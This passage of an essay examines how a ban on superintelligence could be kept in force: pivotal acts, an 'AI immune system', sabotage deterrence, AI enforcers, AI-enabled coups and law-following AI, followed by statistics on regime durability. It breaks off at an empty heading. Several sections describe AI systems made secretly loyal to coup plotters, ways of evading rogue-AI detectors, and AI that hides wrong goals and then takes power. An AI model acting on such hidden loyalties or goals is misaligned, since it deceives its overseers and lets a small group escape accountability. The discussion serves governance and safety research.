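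In the second post, Critch suggests how something like Idea A could come about without a single actor. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can cut off any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built or installed parts of it in their own jurisdictions. Though he doesn't promise that a pivotal process would succeed, he thinks it would be safer, because the world wouldn't change all at once, and easier, because nobody would alarm everyone else by planning to change it alone.

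### "Humanity should do X" is not a plan

A commenter on Critch's first post complained that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most institutions don't. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. On this account, they are more pessimistic than Critch about what evidence can achieve, and are not committing the fallacy he accuses them of.

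Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the second post that the immune system sounded mild only because Critch had left out the details. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such things are scary.

Bensinger distinguished two meanings of "safer" in the same discussion. A project may be less likely to cause a disaster, or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators held back COVID tests early in the pandemic, they prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more from the lack of tests. A company that renounces pivotal acts could likewise do no damage itself while somebody else destroys the world. He also objected to treating the subject as shameful, since even a 10% chance that humanity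 will need such an act would justify discussing it openly. Another participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act is the solution at 2–5%. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes are what save it.

Someone else thought a company's intentions hardly matter, because a company with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do and get good advice. Such advice might prevent rash decisions, but it would do much less about distrustful staff and frightened rivals, who would cause trouble in the years before any AGI existed.

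Critch originally wrote of "legitimate global regulatory efforts", and one reader of the first post objected to the word "legitimate". The reader gave the example of a COVID test invented in 2020. Critics could say that it doesn't work, that it has side effects, that the regulator hasn't approved it, or that the inventor's boss won't allow it. Calling the test illegitimate treats these complaints as though each implied the others. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and changed the wording to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

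The criticism is fair, and it also clarifies Critch's own case. Most of his objections concern how employees, competitors and governments would react. Those reactions would cause problems even for an act that had normative legitimacy because it was morally justified. They would matter much less to a company that could keep its plan secret or was already too strong to stop.

Another commenter described the dispute as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, while a ruler who had taken over the world would need no special technology. The commenter thought neither case was plausible, so a realistic plan needs some of both, and more of one if it has less of the other. Critch liked this description and added that technical ability mostly helps one actor do good alone, while political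 ability mostly helps many actors respect each other's boundaries and consent.

If that is right, a strong enough AI can make up for missing consent, at least when the act is carried out. Whether it can still do so years later depends on what the act leaves behind.

### Who holds the power afterwards?

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, agrees that a small group has no right to decide humanity's future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but he doesn't expect one, and thinks whoever is able to prevent extinction will have to do it. In his view, that group should avoid locking in its own values or those of any present-day society. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to lock in their morals two thousand years ago. He proposes ending the acute risk period first, making no lasting decisions while it continues, and afterwards leaving the big questions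 to a process that allows moral progress.

He gives several reasons for optimism about the handover. Science has a good record on hard problems, and humanity could take its time once nobody was about to destroy the world with AI. Alignment researchers have already made progress on how to hand over the decisions, a problem that doesn't seem very tricky to him. He also thinks that most people would prefer to leave room for moral growth, that the serious alignment researchers he knows of are all trying to avoid imposing their own values, and that anyone competent enough to end the danger would probably also be sensible enough to step back. A foreign government would have no good way to check whether that was true of the group in charge, and it would also have to worry about whoever controlled the AI next.

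*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. Christiano argues that no single step has to be decisive, because aligned AI systems can reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a rogue AI could otherwise exploit to grow. A commenter on Critch's first post had similarly suggested that a safe leading project could protect people through defence, deterrence and deal-making without shutting anyone down, but later conceded that caution takes time and a careful leader might lose its lead.

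Christiano also objects that the acts Yudkowsky describes would require power out of proportion to their aims, which are often limited, such as restricting powerful computers. He argues that a company with enough hard power to impose that on every government could also dictate a new world order, and that states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks they would respond much more effectively than Yudkowsky assumes. Christiano admits that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international coordination that has often failed in easier cases, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

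### Does the act stay one-time?

Soares's two steps are ending the danger and handing over the decisions. Between them, something has to keep the danger from returning, and what that requires depends on the kind of act that ended it.

| What the act does | What it leaves behind | Who must keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a capacity for good | Nothing that anyone needs to guard | Nobody |
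| Removes a capacity that people can rebuild | People who know how to rebuild it | Whoever must find it and remove it again |
| Installs a permanent controller | An institution or AI that stops rivals | The controller's operators, and anyone able to evade or overthrow it |

The eradication of smallpox comes close to removing something for good. Countries stopped vaccinating, and people born since then have stayed free of the disease without having to agree to anything. Even so, two laboratories kept the virus, and somebody has to guard it. The campaign was also far from unilateral, because it needed cooperation from every country where the disease still circulated. An AI equivalent is hard to imagine, since much of the capacity to build AI is knowledge, which survives the loss of any number of machines.

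If a group destroyed GPUs, people could build more, and destroying them again would be harder each time. If a dangerous training run needed 100,000 chips at the time of the act, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite in the MIRI draft, it would need only about 400 chips five years later. Progress would probably slow because researchers would have few chips for experiments, but even at half speed the number would fall to about 6,400. Bensinger, in the discussion under Soares's post, expects that an ordinary personal computer will eventually be enough. If so, no amount of hardware destruction would end the danger, and the group would have to monitor everyone's computers permanently instead of acting once.

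A controller needs constant upkeep. In the comments on Critch's second post, two readers discussed how an automated system could detect rogue AI, and one of them arrived at four possibilities. An imprecise detector would shut down every computer if it acted quickly, or miss the rogue AI if it hesitated. A precise detector that nobody ever updates would require its designers to have solved a very hard problem once and for all. A precise detector with regular updates might work, but an attacker could target the people who write and deliver the updates. This last version seems the most realistic, and it depends on reliable staff for as long as the system runs.

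The same goes for the AI immune system, although Critch wants many institutions to build it. A pivotal process gets more people to agree at the start, which might well make them more willing to maintain the result, but somebody still has to maintain it. Yudkowsky's questions about who would run the devices also apply to his own proposals.

Only permanently removing a capacity, then, avoids the need for lasting acceptance. A controller might manage without acceptance if AI could do all the guarding, but consent would then be unnecessary because the AI kept guarding, and it would matter little that the founding act happened only once.

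Soares's partial answer is that the controller could be temporary. He suggests that humanity might settle on a better process quite soon if AI systems or digital copies of human minds did most of the thinking. A short interim would be easier to sustain than a long one, but somebody would have to declare it over, and that would presumably be the people in charge of the controller.

### Threatening sabotage

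In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that great powers restrain each other without any decisive act. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any state that seeks dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

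*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects both a national project to win control of superintelligence and a voluntary moratorium. Satellites could easily spot an American crash programme in the desert, and China would not wait for it to succeed. A moratorium would fail because armed forces want exactly the hazardous capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of secret work. The paper argues that states will break such treaties without the threat of force. A standoff needs no long negotiations, since each government only has to recognise the position it is already in.

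This proposal belongs with the acts that someone must be able to repeat. Each government has to keep watching the others and stay able to disable their projects, so the standoff is a kind of standing arrangement, though it needs very little legitimacy. Detection and punishment can satisfy the inequality g ≤ pF + v on their own, so the sense of obligation v can be zero.

Nuclear deterrence is decent evidence that such an order can last for decades. Neither superpower thought the other had a right to threaten it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the two governments did agree to protect the balance, through the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But the United States left that treaty in 2002 and deterrence survived, so this kind of consent may have been useful but not essential.

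Deterrence is harder with AI because the threat has to stop states from developing something, and a data centre used to prepare a bid for dominance may look just like one used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear how they would escalate, allow inspections, and perhaps install joint off-switches. These measures require agreement, which governments would have to keep renewing as the technology changed.

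They don't intend the standoff to last for decades either. They hope that leaders made rich by AI will see more to gain from trade and grow less hostile, and that states will then develop superintelligence slowly, under multilateral supervision, and negotiate how to share the benefits. The prospect of shared wealth is a rather weak reason to expect governments to move from fear to consent after years of preparing to sabotage each other.

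### MIRI's move towards a treaty

MIRI has changed its emphasis since 2022. That year Soares wrote that putting all AGI work under a single global project wasn't attainable, though he supported more modest coordination. By 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart had written a MIRI report, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, on how to verify international AI agreements. The full draft agreement followed in November 2025.

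One likely reason is that the kind of pivotal act Yudkowsky described needs an aligned AI to carry it out. In 2022, Soares already thought humanity would most probably fail at alignment and destroy itself. A treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence doesn't need an aligned AI, although it needs many governments to cooperate for decades. The draft still has something in common with a pivotal act, since it lets members use force against countries that never joined.

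## The argument that AI enforcers could replace consent

Hume's argument that rulers depend on opinion assumes human guards. If the guards were AI systems, a government might be able to keep an order in place for a very long time whatever anyone thought of it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of the AI strategy research institute Forethought, makes a detailed case for this. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One of its example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, so a ban on superintelligence would presumably qualify too.

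By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They don't need superintelligence, but they do make some large assumptions:

- Developers can reliably align such systems with whatever goal the institution has.
- The institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and tries to keep it.
- A large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

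So the argument assumes that at least the powerful governments consent at the start. AI is then supposed to remove the need for their continued consent, and for anyone else's consent at any point. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such an institution is feasible, and they say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

### What has ended states

They look at why governments have failed to last, and argue that each cause could disappear.

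| Cause | Examples | Why it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years; the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
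| New technology and values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant institution would be too far ahead for any invention to rescue its opponents |
| Internal rebellion | Coups and revolutions | Automated forces would replace possible rebels and overpower the rest |

AI does least about foreign intervention, since only a world government would remove that threat. The evidence on ageing is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Caplan also argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. AI enforcers with fixed goals wouldn't lose faith in this way.

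### Armies that can't desert

A rebellion can succeed if the army or another group the institution depends on joins it or stands aside, or if the rebels are strong enough to win despite that group's opposition. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could rule out both. Machines that share the institution's goals would neither join a revolt nor stand aside, and a large enough gap in power would make fighting them hopeless. The cascades that Kuran and Granovetter describe couldn't spread through an army of these machines, because its members wouldn't be waiting to see what the others did.

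Strikes wouldn't work either if AI systems ran the power stations, factories and ministries, because people could no longer hurt the institution by staying at home. They would have to actively harm it, and the institution could watch for that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of it.

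Finnveden and colleagues consider giving every person a full-time AI watcher. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour. Together, those chips probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, each watcher would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost some $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the annual bill would drop to $7 trillion in 8 to 26 years, and AGI might make the world much richer in the meantime.

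They think this much surveillance would be far more than necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping into space. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage to a system with such centralised power.

### What happens to felt obligation

In the compliance inequality, g ≤ pF + v, near-certain detection makes the felt obligation v unnecessary, provided that the penalty F is larger than the gain g, which it may not be for superintelligence. But AI enforcers could also stop the attempts they detect. A cheat would then get the gain only if they missed the attempt, and would comply if

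(1 − p)g ≤ pF + v

In the earlier case, with a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 500, even certain punishment was not enough to deter an attempt. If enforcers can also stop the attempts they detect, a 67% chance of detection is enough to deter people who feel no obligation. An obligation worth 60 lowers the required chance to 63%, and resentment worth 50 raises it to 70%. An agency that detects 99% of attempts could ignore these differences.

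This argument seriously challenges the idea that lasting rules need legitimacy. It is less convincing when a single successful violation would be a disaster, because some people will try even when the odds make it foolish. Suppose the enforcers stop 99.99% of attempts to build superintelligence and there are 100 attempts a year. The ban then has a 1% chance of failing each year and a 37% chance of lasting a century. If wider acceptance reduced the attempts to 10 a year, the chance of lasting a century would rise to 90%. Better enforcers could achieve the same by stopping 99.999% of attempts, so legitimacy stops mattering only when enforcement is extremely close to perfect.

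### How a small group could get such enforcers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the point that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because people throughout society were so dissatisfied. He thinks that powerful enough AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government lacks. The paper doesn't assume that most of the world's powers agree to anything.

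Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, all of which require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025:

- Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders, and a crisis might rush them into service before anyone had settled what they should do with illegal ones.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have its AI researchers make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and those systems could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's robots.
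- A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for designing weapons, hacking and political strategy.

Coup plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene, and Davidson suggests that 10% of an automated force might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, though he calls the number "very made up".

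As countermeasures, the report first proposes rules that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that no single official should command enough military AI to stage one. To enforce these rules, it says developers should let independent teams try to break their safeguards, audit models for secret loyalties, and adopt security that even a chief executive can't bypass. It also says governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and companies should share their most powerful systems with auditors and several branches of government so that nobody has exclusive access.

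These measures would deliberately make rulers depend on other people again, much as they depend on soldiers and officials now. They also create a problem for proposals to have one world agency enforce an AI ban with the best AI available. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single centralised project makes coups more likely, partly because no outsider would have good enough AI to check it for secret loyalties.

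### People can refuse during the changeover

People have to design, pay for and deploy a loyal robot army, and for some years human soldiers will still be able to refuse orders. Davidson says that American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution, so a president who wanted their help with a coup would probably not get it. Consent therefore matters a great deal during the changeover to robot soldiers, even if it matters much less later.

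But people might not realise what they were agreeing to. The officials who approve robots for the army would be deciding on defence procurement, and they might dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could also become stable gradually, first investing enough to last a few decades and later enough to last a few centuries. There might never be a clear moment of lock-in, so people who would reject a permanent order could still approve every step towards it.

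Some of these steps may not need advanced AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that the features that enable authoritarianism don't necessarily need highly accurate or advanced systems.

Davidson expects that even a president with a robot army would prefer people to see him as legitimate, and would use no more force than he had to. He would then have some reason to seek legitimacy, but he could keep ruling without it.

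### Rivals and divided controllers

The argument assumes uncontested dominance, which is far from the present situation. If the United States and China both had AI forces, each government might be safe from its own people but not from the other government. These forces would do little to preserve the MIRI draft agreement, which could collapse if either country withdrew. They might even make withdrawal easier, since a government with loyal AI forces would have less to fear from citizens who supported the ban.

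Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Each government would consent once, and the systems would prevent it from defecting later. This might be the most attractive use of AI enforcement for a treaty, because the parties would not have to trust future governments to keep their predecessors' promises.

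But each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't made the enforcers secretly loyal to itself. Davidson and colleagues think such loyalties could be extremely hard to find, especially for auditors with weaker AI than the developer's. Two governments with similar AI would have a better chance of finding them. In the interview, Davidson proposes that one company's system could control a military robot while another company's system could shut it down. If Washington and Beijing divided control of the enforcers this way, each could block enforcement against itself, as each already could on the two-member council in the MIRI draft.

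The people in charge of the AI may also fall out with each other. The machines need instructions for what to do if the committee they obey splits, or if the one person they obey dies. An open split in the ruling group, which is Przeworski's condition for the fall of an authoritarian government, could therefore still occur.

Finnveden and colleagues would store the institution's goals in AI systems that act as judges and start afresh for each difficult case. These judges could settle disputes only if the controllers had given up the power to overrule them. A ruler who wanted AI in order to get his own way might not agree to that.

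### AI that obeys the law

Developers could instead build AI that refuses to act as anyone's private army. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it is to their advantage, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being searched. In the compliance inequality, a henchman weighs g against pF and has no v. People obey the law partly because they respect it, and the proposal would give AI agents a similar motive.

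O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules on harming others. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and would let agents take some legal risks. Anyone who wanted to use an agent in government might first have to show that it follows the law. Requiring this proof beforehand matters because governments are hard to punish afterwards. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president can pardon those who commit crimes for him.

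O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report little dispute among participants that the threat of lawsuits would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. They also argue that democratically passed laws are a much more legitimate constraint on AI than moral principles from outside the law. If governments adopted this idea, AI enforcers would depend on consent in a new way, because an AI inspector would stop enforcing a ban once the legislature repealed it, whatever the head of the agency wanted.

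The proposal has several gaps. AI that serves its user loyally won't follow the law by default, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for such AI henchmen if they are sold. The law might not forbid the dangerous orders either. Davidson thinks robots that answer only to the president would violate the spirit of the American Constitution, but he isn't confident they would violate its text. And an AI army might not prevent a coup just by refusing to join it, if Davidson is right that 10% of the army, loyal to the plotters, could win while the rest stood by.

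An international ban also raises the question of whose law the enforcers should follow. The members' rules could permit an attack on a country outside the MIRI agreement even if that country's law made the attack a crime.

Strict enforcement might also make a ban less popular. The workshop report notes that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automated monitoring can enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended. A ruler with perfect enforcers could ignore this resentment, but it would matter as soon as the enforcers failed.

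At least one company has already told its AI to refuse some orders on grounds of legitimacy. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith and others, which describes the values it wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from it in which Anthropic tells Claude not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The passage compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

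If such training works, people who want to seize power will need either a convincing claim to it or a different AI. But the AI then has to judge normative legitimacy, and a company has decided how it should do so. An article in Lawfare raises the question of where the power to confer constitutional authority comes from.

### Drift and misalignment

AI enforcers might also change their goals as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues would deal with this by regularly resetting the systems to tested versions, having less experienced copies supervise them, and putting important decisions to a majority vote. Voting works well against random errors. If each of five systems independently goes wrong 1% of the time, a majority goes wrong in only about one case in 100,000. Voting doesn't help if all five share a flaw, which is quite likely if they are copies of one model.

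As a last resort, the institution could avoid any ideas or situations that might change its AI systems' goals, even if this meant halting philosophy and technological progress. Under a ban limited to AI, other technologies would keep changing, so the enforcers would have to keep learning.

A system might also have had the wrong goals from the beginning and hidden them. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could stage a successful coup with AI of this kind and then lose power to the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Such states can't threaten an AI agent into obedience, and its loyalty to the nation or the party would be simulated. They would also face growing numbers of disaffected citizens whose work was no longer needed. These are good reasons to doubt that a dictator would get reliable AI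 enforcers by default. But they don't refute Finnveden and colleagues, who assume that alignment has been solved, because an aligned system wouldn't need to be threatened.

That assumption is a problem for using AI to enforce a ban on superintelligence. If developers could align any AI, much of the reason for the ban would disappear. If they couldn't align even human-level AI, the enforcers themselves would be dangerous. Such enforcers therefore make sense only if developers can align human-level systems but not much smarter ones.

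Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons to think AI enforcers could replace consent. The enforcers needn't be smarter than people, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to align them because it would have no competitors. But someone would have to train them, and the MIRI draft's limits on training and research might prevent that. The parties would probably have to exempt the enforcers from those limits or build them before the limits took effect.

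### Would it be good if it lasted?

An order that could survive without consent might still be terrible to live under. Finnveden and colleagues say that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. They also note that the AI systems might be able to suffer, in which case constantly testing and resetting them could be a great wrong.

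They still see a case for some stability. People might want to protect basic human rights permanently, or prevent anyone from ever locking in something worse. They suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. This would answer part of Jefferson's complaint about binding later generations, because those generations could repeal what they disliked.

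People would have a say in such an institution because its founders had chosen to give them one. Today's rulers have a more selfish reason to listen, since they need soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Davidson and colleagues compare AI to oil. Governments that live off oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and governments that could live off taxes on AI companies might too. Founders who wanted voting to survive would therefore have to build it in while other people still had the power to insist on it.

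They would also have to decide how much illegal change to allow. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law, and worried that law-following AI would make countries too stable. Davidson agreed that even a careful version might lock in too much. Once AI runs the government and the army, he said, its design will already contain an answer to whether California could break away. He suggested that when the law is unclear, the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. That would probably not have helped the American colonists, because their rebellion was plainly illegal.

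## Statistical studies of how long regimes and constitutions survive

No government or treaty has yet relied on AI enforcers, so all the statistics on how long political orders last come from orders that people enforced. Political scientists have measured how long hundreds of autocracies and constitutions lasted and looked for what the long-lived ones had in common. The autocracies matter most here because many kept power for decades without ever winning a free election.

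### What counts as the end of a regime

Researchers first have to decide what they are timing. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records the breakdown of autocratic regimes whether or not democracy follows. It defines a regime as a leadership group and the basic rules it follows, so a regime can outlive any one ruler. It gives the example of Egypt, where Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat, hoping to end his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the regime continued.

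About half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another, according to Geddes and colleagues, whose data cover 280 autocratic regimes. Counting only transitions to democracy would miss these changes, while timing individual leaders would count too many, since a ruling party that replaces its leader every ten years would appear as a series of failed regimes.

The same problem would come up with an AI ban. The ban could survive on paper, with all its members still in the treaty, even if inspectors stopped visiting or members kept raising the limits until they no longer prevented anything.

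### Estimating the yearly risk of collapse

To estimate a hazard rate, researchers usually give each country one row of data per year and mark it 1 if the regime fell that year and 0 if it didn't. They then fit an equation such as

log(h / (1 − h)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where h is the hazard rate and each x is some feature of the regime or country, such as its income. If a feature has the coefficient b, a one-unit increase in it multiplies the odds of collapse, h / (1 − h), by e^b.

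This method handles regimes that were still in power when the data ended well. Communist China, for example, had lasted 60 years by 2009. Leaving it out of a study that stopped that year would discard one of the longest-lived regimes, while recording its lifespan as 60 years would wrongly imply that it had collapsed. The yearly rows avoid both errors because they record 60 years without a collapse and nothing about later years. Regimes that began before the data start are harder to handle, because those that had already collapsed by then never appear.

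In *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, Kailitz and Stockemer (2017) fitted such models to nearly 4,000 country-years of autocracy between 1946 and 2009. They sorted autocracies into six types by who holds power and how they justify it. One type, the electoral autocracy, holds multiparty elections that are unfair or don't constrain the ruler. In another, the personalist autocracy, one person rules with almost no limits.

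| Type of autocracy | Mean duration (years) | Yearly risk of collapse | Yearly risk, allowing for co-optation and repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling monarchy | 21.6 | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 20.3 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Personalist | 12.5 | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Electoral | 11.1 | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| One-party, not communist | 8.4 | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Military | 8.4 | 26.7% | 4.1% |

The first set of risks is for a hypothetical country in the 1990s that doesn't depend on natural resources and is otherwise typical. The coefficient for communist regimes is −1.15 relative to other one-party regimes, which means their odds of collapse are roughly a third of those for other one-party regimes (e^−1.15 ≈ 0.32).

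Weighting the six mean durations by the number of country-years gives 13.6 years, almost exactly the overall mean of 13.7 that Kailitz and Stockemer report. This suggests that they averaged how old regimes were in each year observed, rather than how old they were when they fell.

Even the most durable regime types look short-lived compared with what a long AI ban would require. With a constant annual hazard of 3.6%, a monarchy has an even chance of lasting 19 years and less than a 3% chance of lasting a century. A ban with a 90% chance of lasting a century would need a hazard about 34 times lower.

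### Why monarchies and communist regimes last

Kailitz and Stockemer explain the ranking by how each regime justifies itself. A monarchy that claims to rule by birthright also creates an aristocracy, whose members would lose their privileges if the monarchy fell. A communist party that claims to lead history toward a goal creates officials whose careers depend on the party. Members of these elites may fight each other for the top job, but few want to abolish the system. Soldiers who seize power, by contrast, usually promise to restore order and then leave, so a junta can give up power even when its members are united.

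Kailitz and Stockemer make clear that they used the type of regime as a stand-in for its justification and did not measure whether anyone believed the justification, so their finding is limited as evidence for legitimacy. They also say that a justification can hold an elite together after its members have become cynical, because those members still benefit. That is much closer to what Hume called an opinion of interest than to legitimacy in Weber's sense.

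Part of the ranking also depends on the choice of model. After adding measures of co-optation and repression, Kailitz and Stockemer estimate a yearly risk of only 4.1% for military regimes, which had looked the most fragile. Their repression data begin in the 1970s, so the second model uses about 2,200 country-years and covers a partly different period. They write that co-optation shortens the lives of autocracies, but the coefficients in their table imply the opposite. Monarchies and communist regimes are the most durable in both models.

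The communist figure rests on less independent evidence than the number of country-years implies. Most of the communist governments that fell did so between 1989 and 1991, partly because others had fallen, so a model that treats each collapse as a separate event will overstate the precision of its estimates. Kailitz and Stockemer also left out East Germany for lack of data.

Kailitz and Stockemer's results conflict with an earlier finding by Geddes and her colleagues, summarised in Gerschewski's *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, that one-party regimes last longer than personalist and military ones. When Kailitz and Stockemer separate communist regimes from other one-party regimes, the others last an average time or less. If they are right, having a single ruling party does little to help a regime last unless the party's members have a strong reason to keep the system.

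Popular pressure can break even a united elite, though the public may have mattered little for decades before. Kailitz and Stockemer write that mass movements have overthrown most of the communist regimes and ruling monarchies that have fallen. They think such regimes become vulnerable when public pressure forces the elite to water down its justification for ruling, as happened in the Soviet Union's last years.

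### Gerschewski's three pillars

In Gerschewski's model, legitimation, repression and co-optation each protect a regime against a different threat. Legitimation keeps ordinary people from rising up, repression keeps opponents from organising, and co-optation keeps generals, business leaders and other insiders from splitting the ruling group.

Following the political scientist David Easton, he divides the support that legitimation produces into specific and diffuse support. People give specific support in return for benefits such as growth, jobs and safe streets. Diffuse support is a longer-term attachment to what the regime stands for, which can come from ideology, religion, nationalism, a charismatic leader or fear of a foreign enemy. A government with plenty of diffuse support can survive a recession that might bring down one with only specific support.

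Gerschewski thinks that most regimes must constantly use money and power to maintain their pillars, but that sometimes a pillar starts to strengthen itself. He compares this to a telephone network, where a fifth user raises the number of possible connections from 12 to 20. In North Korea in the late 1950s, each new prison camp and police office made the others more useful, and the security agencies became more effective as they learned to coordinate. Burma's generals collected incriminating evidence about their own officers and gave each one enough benefits to stay loyal, but not enough to grow too strong.

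The pillars can also reinforce one another. A government can buy off a potential opposition leader, then use repression to make it more dangerous for anyone else to take that role. Legitimation saves money on both, because a government with willing subjects needs fewer police and fewer bribes. A higher v in the compliance inequality has the same effect.

Gerschewski cites Beatriz Magaloni's study of Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which won real public support while the economy grew and kept power for most of the twentieth century. The voters who removed it in 2000 were largely younger people who didn't remember the years of growth. A ban on superintelligence could lose support in a similar way. Its main benefit would be that a catastrophe didn't happen, and people born thirty years later would never have felt the fear that led their parents to accept the ban.

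Gerschewski used these cases to illustrate the model and conceded that they weren't systematic evidence. Testing the model requires measuring legitimacy in places where people may be afraid to say what they think.

### Measuring support that people may be faking

Gerschewski suggests measuring specific support by what the government delivers, such as growth, school enrolment or low crime. This assumes people are grateful for those things. Diffuse support is harder to measure, and he proposes counting protests, asking experts on each country, or comparing the rulers' official promises with reality.

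Protest is the easiest of these to count and probably the worst measure of legitimacy. People who don't protest may be content or terrified, and a rise in protest may only mean that policing has eased. In *Die drei Säulen und das Überleben elektoraler Autokratien*, a later reply to other researchers, Gerschewski (2017) concluded that protest counts should be used only to measure protest. He warned that anyone who infers legitimacy from them ends up assuming that a regime is legitimate until it no longer is. Sceptics such as Marquez make this complaint, among others, about the whole concept of legitimacy.

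A list experiment can reduce some of the fear of answering a survey honestly. Researchers ask half the respondents how many of three statements they agree with, and ask the other half the same question with a fourth statement added, such as "I support the president". Nobody reveals a view on any particular statement. If the average answer is 1.4 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, about 60% of people agree with the fourth statement. But this only estimates a group's views at one moment, and researchers can't run it for past populations, such as the Soviet Union of 1950. Survival studies need decades of data from many countries, including those that don't let independent researchers in.

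The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that collects experts' ratings of political systems, avoids the problem by recording how rulers justify themselves. El-Menshawy, in *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying*, describes its four kinds of claim:

- ideological, such as building socialism
- personalist, based on the leader's special qualities
- rational-legal, based on laws and procedures
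- performance, such as economic growth

These ratings let researchers compare countries and follow changes over time. El-Menshawy argues, for instance, that personalist rulers are especially vulnerable to economic crises because they can't easily blame anybody else. But the ratings describe only what governments say about themselves, which their subjects may not believe. A government might even talk more about its right to rule when people have begun to doubt it.

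### Testing the model on elections

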